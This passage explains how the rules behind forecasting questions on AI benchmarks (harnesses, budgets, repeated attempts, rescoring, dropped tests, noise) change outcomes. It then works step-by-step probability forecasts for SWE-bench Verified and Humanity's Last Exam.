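OpenAI later argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test held its models back for a different reason. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two general settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its oldest messages.

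With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a gain of 1.40 log-odds, about the same as going from 50% to 80%. The model's official score, on the harder games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, was 7.8%.

Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The next table shows the semi-private game scores reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

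| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A question about whether a model would reach 80% by the end of September would have resolved Yes or No depending on the harness. ARC Prize now reports both results on its leaderboard. The phrase "the official score" would have been clear in a question written in March, but it became ambiguous in September.

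A lower threshold would have avoided the problem. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* resolves only on scores from ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, and Astra passed 50% with both harnesses. In June 2026, traders on this small market had given a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before 2027.

Comparing scores from different harnesses also distorts the measured pace of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 3.0 in log-odds. The mixed comparison gives a rise of 9.4, about three times as much.

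If a question accepts any system, results from specially built harnesses count too. Claude Opus 5 had earlier scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed every level with a harness that Nvidia built, according to TNW. Forecasters of such questions have to estimate how hard outside teams will work on the benchmark, as well as how good the next model will be.

### Budgets, tools and repeated attempts

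Conditions other than the harness also change a model's score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger computing budgets than usual, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models could also submit many answers to the same task, which counted as solved if any answer was correct.

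The next table shows the average gains in percentage points. The first column compares the usual token budget with the larger one, and the second compares the first submission with the best result after repeated submissions. The two gains overlap, so adding them would count part of the improvement twice.

| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 17.3 |
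| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, either change is larger than the 10 points between 80% and 90%. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems, and the gain has a reported margin of ±11 points. Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little with a larger budget, mainly because testers already use large ones. For most forecasts on those benchmarks, the number of attempts will matter more than the budget.

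Repeated attempts raise scores much more when the model is told whether each answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A rule that allows one submitted answer per task excludes both gains. If the rules don't mention attempts, a developer's best score from several attempts may count.

Search tools can change what a test measures. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the benchmark's April 2025 revision included a check for questions that a model answered correctly with search but not without it. Human reviewers then removed the ones that were easy to find on the web. A forecaster should therefore keep scores with and without tools in separate series.

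Developers now sell one model with several effort settings. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its maximum setting than at its low one, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. A tester with a limited budget might run only the cheaper settings and miss that the model can cross the question's threshold, which the developer's own test would show.

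### When the scoring or the tasks change

ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April 2026, less than three weeks after launch. The human baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, and is now the median player who completed the level. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a single level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient run on one level can make up for a weak run on another.

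The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to reduce the role of luck. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the shortest route. If players were scored against one unusually efficient human, a single unlucky choice could largely determine their score.

The change can greatly affect the score on a single level. Suppose the second-best human needed 10 actions, the median human 14, and the AI system 20. The system's score rises from (10/20)², or 25%, to (14/20)², or 49%. Across the whole benchmark, ARC Prize estimated an increase of only about half a point for both humans and AI systems. But half a point was a lot for frontier models at the time, since the best scored 0.50% in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*. The leader also changed, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%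 in the March version, to Claude Opus 4.6 in the April version.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several games and new scoring rules on the same day, 14 April, so comparing scores from before and after that date doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

The creator of the Manifold market on ARC-AGI-3 wanted to keep the original scoring, but ARC Prize doesn't publish its results on the private games in enough detail for anyone to recalculate the scores. The creator therefore accepted the new rules, which meant that people who had already traded were now betting on a slightly easier test.

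Revising a benchmark can change scores a lot or hardly at all. The correction of FrontierMath in June 2026 raised scores so much that it could decide a question by itself. After Humanity's Last Exam changed in April 2025, Scale AI moved the old results to a legacy page and reported that models scored about the same on the new version. A forecaster who knows that a maintainer is reviewing a benchmark for errors should consider both possibilities.

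A developer may also revise a published score. TNW, citing an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI's launch page for Astra first listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, and finally at 83%. The answer to a question about whether that model scored at least 80% would have changed from Yes to No and back to Yes. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, so such edits need not be deliberate manipulation. They still make the answer unclear if the question's rules don't specify which version of the page counts.

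### When people stop running the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and recommended that other developers stop too. Anthropic still published a score of 93.9% six weeks later. A question that accepted any developer's score could therefore still resolve Yes, while one that required a score from OpenAI probably could not. Such a decision makes a Yes less likely even when any developer's score counts, because one fewer strong developer might set the record.

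Independent testers often change their benchmarks. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the mathematics contest AIME 2025 from its index in version 4.0 (January 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. Version 5.0 followed in late October. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, now lists nine benchmarks in the index and 14 older ones as legacy.

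Version 5.0 also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a subset of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis had previously tested models on 2,158 text-only questions from the full set of 2,500, and its highest listed score was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new subset. The 12.5-point difference doesn't measure progress, because both the model and the questions changed. The creator of a forecasting question on whether a model would reach 60% on "Humanity's Last Exam, according to Artificial Analysis" would have to decide whether the subset counted.

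Leaving out a few tasks can also matter when a score is near a threshold. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the 16 it couldn't validate on its own systems. A model that solves 435 of the 484 scores 89.9%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 87.0% to 90.2%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves.

A 5% estimate for the risk of failed resolution is too low for a question that stays open for a year and depends on one component of a frequently revised index. With a 30% risk, the 60% from the earlier example falls to 42%, compared with 57% at a 5% risk.

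The risk is greatest when the threshold is above the score at which testers lose interest. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond when the best reported scores were around 94% or 95%. A question about reaching 90% would have resolved Yes long before then, but one about reaching 98% might never get a valid score, even if a future model could achieve it.

### Noise near the threshold

The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. A model that solves 38 scores 88.4%, and one that solves 39 scores 90.7%. If the threshold is 90%, a single lucky answer can decide how the forecasting question resolves.

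The result also depends on how many times the tester runs the model and which run counts. Suppose a model always solves 36 of the 43 problems, never solves three, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other four. It solves 38 on average, but it needs 39 to reach 90%, so it has to solve at least three of the four uncertain problems.

| Score that counts | Chance of reaching 90% |
|---|---|
| Average of five runs | 6% |
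| Single run | 31% |
| Best of five runs | 85% |

The model is equally capable in all three rows. Taking the best of five runs raises its expected score from 88.4% to 91.0%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, call rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get a higher score "benchmaxxing". But the frontier score can be biased upward in the same way even if nobody intends it, because it is the highest score among all models tested.

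ARC Prize's results for Astra may include some of this bias. The semi-private set has 55 games, each worth 1.8 points. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max effort, a gap of less than one game. TNW reports that an embargoed draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, while the published page gave the higher figure. The gap is too small to show that less reasoning works better, but the choice of score could determine how a question with a 99% threshold resolves.

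Artificial Analysis reduces the noise by averaging repeated runs on its smaller tests. It runs a 40-task physics benchmark five times and two command-line benchmarks, with 66 and 70 tasks, three times each. If a question uses one of these averages, a lucky run is much less likely to push the score over the threshold.

Noise affects the starting score too. The current record is more likely to include good luck than bad luck because it is the highest of many scores. A new model that is only slightly better may therefore fail to beat it. When the record is a point or two below the threshold, a forecaster should consider both that it may overstate current ability and that each further test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

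### Why past questions give a misleading base rate

The share of earlier threshold questions that resolved Yes depends heavily on which thresholds the question writers chose, which limits its value as a starting point for a forecast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. For the same score, questions with thresholds of 75% and 80% would both have resolved Yes, while questions with thresholds of 85% and 90% would both have resolved No.

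A question's format also affects how many answers are Yes. In a Manifold market with six score ranges for FrontierMath Tier 4, exactly one range can be right, so the base rate is one in six regardless of AI progress. The market on ARC-AGI-3 had six deadlines from July 2026 to January 2029, plus a "later" option. Astra's result in September 2026 made the first deadline a No and the other five a Yes. Those five answers all describe the same event, so they don't count as five successful predictions of rapid progress.

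Question writers tend to choose round numbers and aim for questions with uncertain answers. If they raise their thresholds whenever progress speeds up, the share of questions that resolve Yes can stay near half for years. The time comparable benchmarks took to go from one score to another is a better base rate than that share, because it doesn't depend on how the questions were written.

### Questions that one release can settle

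Questions that look separate may depend on the release of the same model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 100% on ExploitBench (offensive hacking) and 95.9% on BenchCAD (computer-aided design). ARC Prize published the ARC-AGI-3 results on the same day. One launch could have settled questions about all four benchmarks.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of four questions a 60% chance of a Yes. There is a 60% chance that a strong model appears in time. Each question has a 90% chance of a Yes if it does and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Each question's overall chance is still 60%, but the combined outcomes are very different from those of four independent questions.

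| Outcome | Independent questions | Questions that share a release |
|---|---|---|
| All four Yes | 13% | 39% |
| All four No | 3% | 21% |

With this much dependence, the four questions provide about as much evidence of the forecaster's calibration as one and a half independent questions. If all four forecasts are wrong, the forecaster may have made only one mistake, about the release date. Anyone combining the forecasts, for example to estimate the chance that at least three of the benchmarks saturate, should first forecast the release and then the scores given that release.

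A strong result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee strong results on others. Live Science reports that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, where GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61. The dependence between scores is strongest among benchmarks that test similar skills and weaker across a broad set.

### A checklist for reading the rules

When a question's rules are ambiguous, the forecaster should estimate how likely each interpretation is and weight the forecast accordingly. For example, if the chance of reaching a threshold by the deadline is 90% with the Provider Adapter and 30% with the Standard harness, and the question's creator seems equally likely to choose either one, the forecast should be 60%. Asking the creator to clarify the rules may improve the forecast more than refining the trend estimate would.

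| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does the release date, test date or publication date count? | The 50.3% on MATH appeared on the closing day. |
| Can the developer's own score count? | SWE-bench Verified passed 90% in April 2026 by Anthropic's figure, and in July by independent ones. |
| Must the public have access to the model? | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and abandoned the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. |
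| Which harness counts? | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. |
| What budget, tools and number of attempts do the rules allow? | Repeated submissions added 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. |
| What happens if the scoring or the tasks change? | ARC Prize rescored ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026. |
| Which tasks does the source run? | Artificial Analysis moved from 2,158 questions of Humanity's Last Exam to 1,000. |
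| What happens if the source drops the benchmark? | OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, and Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond. |
| Does a single run, an average or the best run count? | On a 43-problem test, the same model could have a 6%, 31% or 85% chance of reaching 90%. |
| Do later corrections to a published score count? | OpenAI's page listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, 78% and then 83% on FrontierMath. |

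## What does a complete forecast look like?

A complete forecast sets the question's rules, combines a base rate with a fitted trend, and produces a probability that another person could recalculate. In December 2024, extrapolating a straight line made it look almost certain that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% by the end of 2025. The full procedure gives that outcome a probability of about 37%, and the top score at the end of the year was 80.9%. For Humanity's Last Exam, the same procedure gives about a 45% chance that the best text-only score will reach 80% by the end of 2027. Both probabilities depend on weights that another forecaster could reasonably set differently.

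### The procedure

1. Write down the rule for resolution: which tasks, tools and number of attempts count, whose score counts, and the deadline.
2. Take a base rate from comparable benchmarks.
3. Convert the scores to log-odds, fit a line, and find when it reaches the threshold. If the data cover only a few months, try more than one pace.
4. Repeat step 3 with several ceilings, and give each one a weight.
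5. Widen each result for past error, using P = Φ((L − T)/s). L is the line's log-odds at the deadline, T is the threshold's log-odds, and s is the typical error of past forecasts. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%.
6. Average the result with the base rate.
7. Allow for publication delay, then multiply by the chance that the question can resolve as written.
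8. State the probability, and recalculate it with one assumption changed at a time.

The equal weighting in step 6 is a judgement, not a tested rule.

### SWE-bench Verified, as seen in December 2024

When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, the best score was 33.2%. (Kaliaperumal's series begins at 49.0%.) On 20 December, OpenAI announced 71.7% for o3. In log-odds, the score rose from −0.70 to 0.93 in 4.2 months, or 0.385 a month. Reaching 90% requires a further rise of 1.27, which would take 3.3 months at that pace. The extrapolated score therefore reaches 90% around the end of March 2025, nine months before the deadline.

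The starting score depends on the rule. Under AI Digest's one-attempt rule, the best score was about 62%. Starting from that score lowers the pace to 0.281 a month and moves the crossing to June 2025, still well before the deadline.

A forecaster in December 2024 had little data for estimating a base rate. MMLU stood at 67.5% in June 2022 and MATH at 69.6% in June 2023. Neither is recorded as reaching 90% within the following year, although the records are sparse and could miss an earlier crossing. Laplace's rule of succession adds one success and one failure to the count, so zero successes in two cases becomes one in four, or 25%.

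The trend covers only four months, which is a bigger weakness than its starting score. Its pace of 0.281 log-odds a month means that the odds grow 29-fold a year. For comparison, GPQA Diamond had gone from 38.8% to 87.7% in 13 months, or 0.186 a month, and MMLU had averaged only about 0.054 a month since 2020.

The fast pace was also plausible because developers cared about this benchmark. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. There was no strong reason to prefer one pace, so the calculation below weights all three equally.

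For the ceiling, a forecaster knew that experts had screened the tasks but could still suspect that some faults remained, so 95% was a defensible guess. This calculation excludes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, which came out in 2026, and forecasting errors made in 2025. The four contest forecasts for June 2022 had missed by 1.94, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.12 log-odds, which gives a root-mean-square error of 1.0, mostly because of the one large miss on MATH.

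| Pace taken from | Crossing, ceiling 100% | Crossing, ceiling 95% | Chance by the deadline, ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Aug to Dec 2024 | June 2025 | August 2025 | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2025 | December 2025 | 52% |
| MMLU | August 2027 | June 2028 | 5% |

The three chances average 50%, and averaging that with the base rate gives 37%. The trend uses announcement dates, so it needs no extra allowance for delay. Developers were reporting the benchmark at nearly every release, so a 2% risk of failed resolution is reasonable. Including that risk changes the result by less than a percentage point.

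| Step added | Probability of reaching 90% |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 71.7%, widened for past error | over 99% |
| Start from the best single-attempt score, 62% | 96% |
| Weight three paces equally | 61% |
| Lower the ceiling to 95% | 50% |
| Average with the base rate | 37% |
| Allow for delay and failed resolution | 37% |

Allowing for slower progress lowered the probability by 35 percentage points, more than all the other steps combined. Widening the range of outcomes to account for past forecast errors barely changed the probability under the original trend, because that trend was 3.5 log-odds above the threshold by the deadline. In the slow case, widening the range raised the probability from zero to 5%. The direction of past errors also gave no reason to lower the forecast, because the largest error known at the time was an underestimate.

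The score actually rose from 62% to 80.9%, a gain of 0.95 log-odds, or about 0.08 a month, which is between the rates for MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The forecast of 37% has a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.98 for a forecast of 99%. The base rate alone would have scored better, at 0.06, but one outcome isn't enough evidence that base rates deserve more weight than trends.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its scores

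The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in the sciences, engineering and the humanities. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the benchmark's paper, presents it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and most of the others need a short exact answer. Around 14% include an image, which leaves 2,158 text-only questions.

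The makers chose the questions because models failed them. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts competing for $500,000 in prizes submitted more than 70,000 questions. Several leading models failed about 13,000 of these, which then went to human review. The University of Sydney (2026) links this filter to the low launch scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

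The filter also distorts the trend. It kept only the questions that the tested models happened to get wrong, so the launch scores understate what those models could do. A trend line that starts at launch would rise too steeply. OpenAI's o3-mini is a better starting point because it came out after the makers had chosen the questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives o3-mini's text-only score, measured by Scale AI, as 13.4%.

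The February 2025 score in the next table comes from Fortune (2025), and the April 2025 score from Scale AI. The December 2025 score is a company's own claim (Sup AI, 2025), and the February 2026 score comes from Live Science. Claude Fable 5's June figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and its August figure from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*.

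| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 8.3% | Launch version |
| End of January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | Text only |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% | Agent that researches each answer |
| 1 April 2025 | Leader of Scale AI's text-only list | 18.6% | Text only |
| December 2025 | Sup AI | 52.2% | Several models, web search, 1,369 questions |
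| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Highest score at the time, according to Live Science |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No tools, Anthropic's own score |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | Text only, Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Text only, Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Leader of Scale AI's main list | 54.8% | All 2,500 questions |

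The scores seem to rise and fall at random from top to bottom because the table mixes at least three kinds of test. In February 2025, deep research scored 26.6%, nearly three times the leading models' score of about 9%. The drop from that 26.6% to the text-only 18.6% in April doesn't mean that progress reversed. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other lists for often mixing scores from the full exam and the text-only part.

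### Writing the rule for 2027

The forecast is about the highest published score on the 2,158 text-only questions of the original exam, achieved with no tools and one submitted answer per question. The score can come from a developer or an independent tester, and it must appear by 31 December 2027. If nobody publishes a qualifying score of at least 80% by then, the forecast question resolves No.

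This rule excludes Sup AI's score of 52.2%. The company's system combined models, used web search, and retried when its confidence was low. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 44.7% in the same test, so combining models added about 7.5 points.

A complete forecast also needs a rule for scoring refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, because Anthropic's safeguards block some requests about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Artificial Analysis passed refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 46% on the exam. If Opus got 46% of the refused questions right, counting refusals as failures would have lowered Fable's June score from 53.3% to about 49%. The effect was far larger on GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5's score in Vals AI's tests fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The forecast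 uses scores that include a fallback model's answers, as Artificial Analysis's do.

Most important, the rule must specify whether HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question subset, counts. Its top listed score in November 2026 was 80.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a question that accepted HLE-Diamond might already have resolved Yes. But Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* shows that 272 of the subset's questions include an image, so that score isn't text-only. The forecast excludes both HLE-Diamond and HLE-Rolling, a version that the makers keep correcting and partly refill with harder questions.

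### The base rate and the trend

The latest qualifying score is Fable 5's 55.5%, from 25 August 2026. Newer models have probably raised the record, but their HLE-Diamond results can't be converted into scores on the original questions. Reaching 80% requires 1,727 correct answers, 529 more than Fable 5 gave.

The deadline is 16.2 months after 25 August 2026. To rise from 55.5% to 80% by then, an increase of 1.17 in log-odds, the score's odds would need to grow at least 2.4-fold a year. Of the nine benchmarks whose growth in odds appears in the section on past lifetimes, all but MMLU grew faster than that. Applying Laplace's rule to eight out of nine gives a base rate of 82%.

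The trend since o3-mini is less encouraging. From the end of January 2025 to August 2026, the log-odds rose from −1.87 to 0.22, or 0.111 a month. If the ceiling is 100%, the trend line reaches 80% after another 10.5 months, in July 2027. Starting the line from Scale AI's 18.6% in April 2025 makes that date only a month later.

Progress also seems to have slowed in 2026. Between Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4% in February and Fable 5's 55.5% in August, the pace was only 0.044 a month. The slowdown is uncertain because the scores come from different tests. The high scores on HLE-Diamond also suggest models are still improving quickly. The forecast weights the slow pace at 25% and the longer-run pace at 75%.

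### Choosing the ceilings

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the text-only answers in chemistry and biology could be wrong, and the benchmark's makers partly confirmed this. Those subjects make up about 18% of the exam. If every other subject were free of errors, 5.4% of the answers would be wrong and the ceiling would be about 95%. The ceiling would be about 82% if the other subjects had half the error rate, and 70% if they had the same rate. In that last case, models could reach 80% only by reproducing some of the wrong answers.

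Nobody has published a comparable audit of the mathematics questions, the largest group. Mathematicians can often check an answer by calculation, which may keep the error rate lower, but errors in FrontierMath survived expert review. Scale AI itself expects models to hit what it calls a "noise ceiling" on the original exam. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, but that doesn't set a limit for models.

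The typical error is the root-mean-square error of eight forecasts: the four contest forecasts for June 2022 and the four percentage-score forecasts in the AI Digest survey. It is 0.84 log-odds for forecasts made about nine to 13 months ahead. The deadline here is 16 months after the latest score, so the error is rounded up to 1.0.

With a ceiling of 90%, for example, the calculation runs as follows.

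1. The August score has adjusted log-odds of ln(0.555/0.345) = 0.48, and the pace since January 2025 becomes 0.118 a month.
2. After 16.2 months, the line reaches 0.48 + 16.2 × 0.118 = 2.39.
3. The threshold is ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08, so the line is 0.31 above it at the deadline.
4. Dividing by the typical error of 1.0 leaves 0.31, which corresponds to a chance of 62%.

| Ceiling | Weight | Crossing at the pace since January 2025 | Chance by the deadline at that pace | Chance at the pace since February 2026 |
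|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | August 2027 | 70% | 28% |
| 90% | 30% | October 2027 | 62% | 22% |
| 85% | 20% | February 2028 | 44% | 11% |
| Below 80% | 10% | never | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | | 55% | 20% |

Weighting the two paces gives a 47% chance that a model will be able to score 80% by the deadline. Repeating the calculation for other dates, with an error that is larger for later dates, gives a 24% chance by the end of June 2027 and a 71% chance by the end of 2028, with 10% reserved for the possibility that a ceiling makes a score of 80% impossible.

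### From the trend to a final probability

Averaging the trend's 47% with the base rate of 82% gives 64%. As before, the trend needs no extra allowance for delay.

This forecast is much more likely to fail to resolve than the one for SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis has moved the original exam to its legacy tests and may not run it on future models. Scale AI still runs it on new models, and its November 2026 list marked Claude Sonnet 5.5 as new, with a score of 46.1%. But Scale AI scores models on all 2,500 questions, including those with images. Developers may prefer to report HLE-Diamond, where their models score higher.

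However, the original questions are public, and Artificial Analysis spent only about $2,174 to test Fable 5 on them. The forecast therefore assumes that if a model can score 80%, there is a 70% chance someone will publish a qualifying result in time. The 70% is a judgement, not an estimate from data. The final probability is 0.64 × 0.70, or about 45%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

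| Assumption changed | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The pace since January 2025 is certain to continue | 48% |
| The pace since February 2026 is certain to continue | 36% |
| The ceiling is 95% | 49% |
| The ceiling is 85% | 41% |
| The ceiling is below 80% | about 0% |
| The typical error is 0.65 instead of 1.0 | 45% |
| The forecast uses the trend alone, without the base rate | 33% |
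| A model had already scored 61.4% in late September 2026 | 50% |
| The chance of a qualifying publication is 90% | 58% |
| The chance of a qualifying publication is 50% | 32% |
| Only Artificial Analysis' scores count, with a 20% chance that it tests the original exam again | 13% |
| HLE-Diamond counts too | nearly 100% |

Depending on how the question is worded, the forecast ranges from 13% to nearly 100%. The choice between the two paces changes it by only 12 points, partly because the estimate before the last step gives half its weight to a base rate that ignores both the recent pace and the ceiling. A forecaster who trusts the trend more should expect larger changes.

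Changing the typical error makes almost no difference because its effects cancel out. A smaller error raises the chance of reaching the threshold by the deadline in scenarios where the trend line crosses it before then, and lowers that chance in scenarios where the line crosses afterwards. The change would matter much more if the threshold were far above or below the trend.

### The most informative new result

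A text-only run of Claude Fable 5.2 or another leading model on the original questions would change the forecast most. A score of 80% would settle the forecast. Claude Fable 5.2's result on HLE-Diamond makes that score possible, though not likely if many of the original answers are wrong.

A lower score could still change the forecast. The trend line is at about 63% in late November 2026. A score of 60% is close to that, so it would leave the forecast almost unchanged, at 43%. A score of 75% would raise the forecast to 61%. It would also show that someone still tests new models on the original exam. If that raised the chance of a later qualifying publication from 70% to 85%, the forecast would be about 75%.

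An audit could lower the forecast the most. If experts checked a random sample of the text-only questions and found that well over 20% of the answers were wrong, the forecast would fall to nearly zero, however good the next models were. An error rate of only 5% would raise the forecast by about four points.
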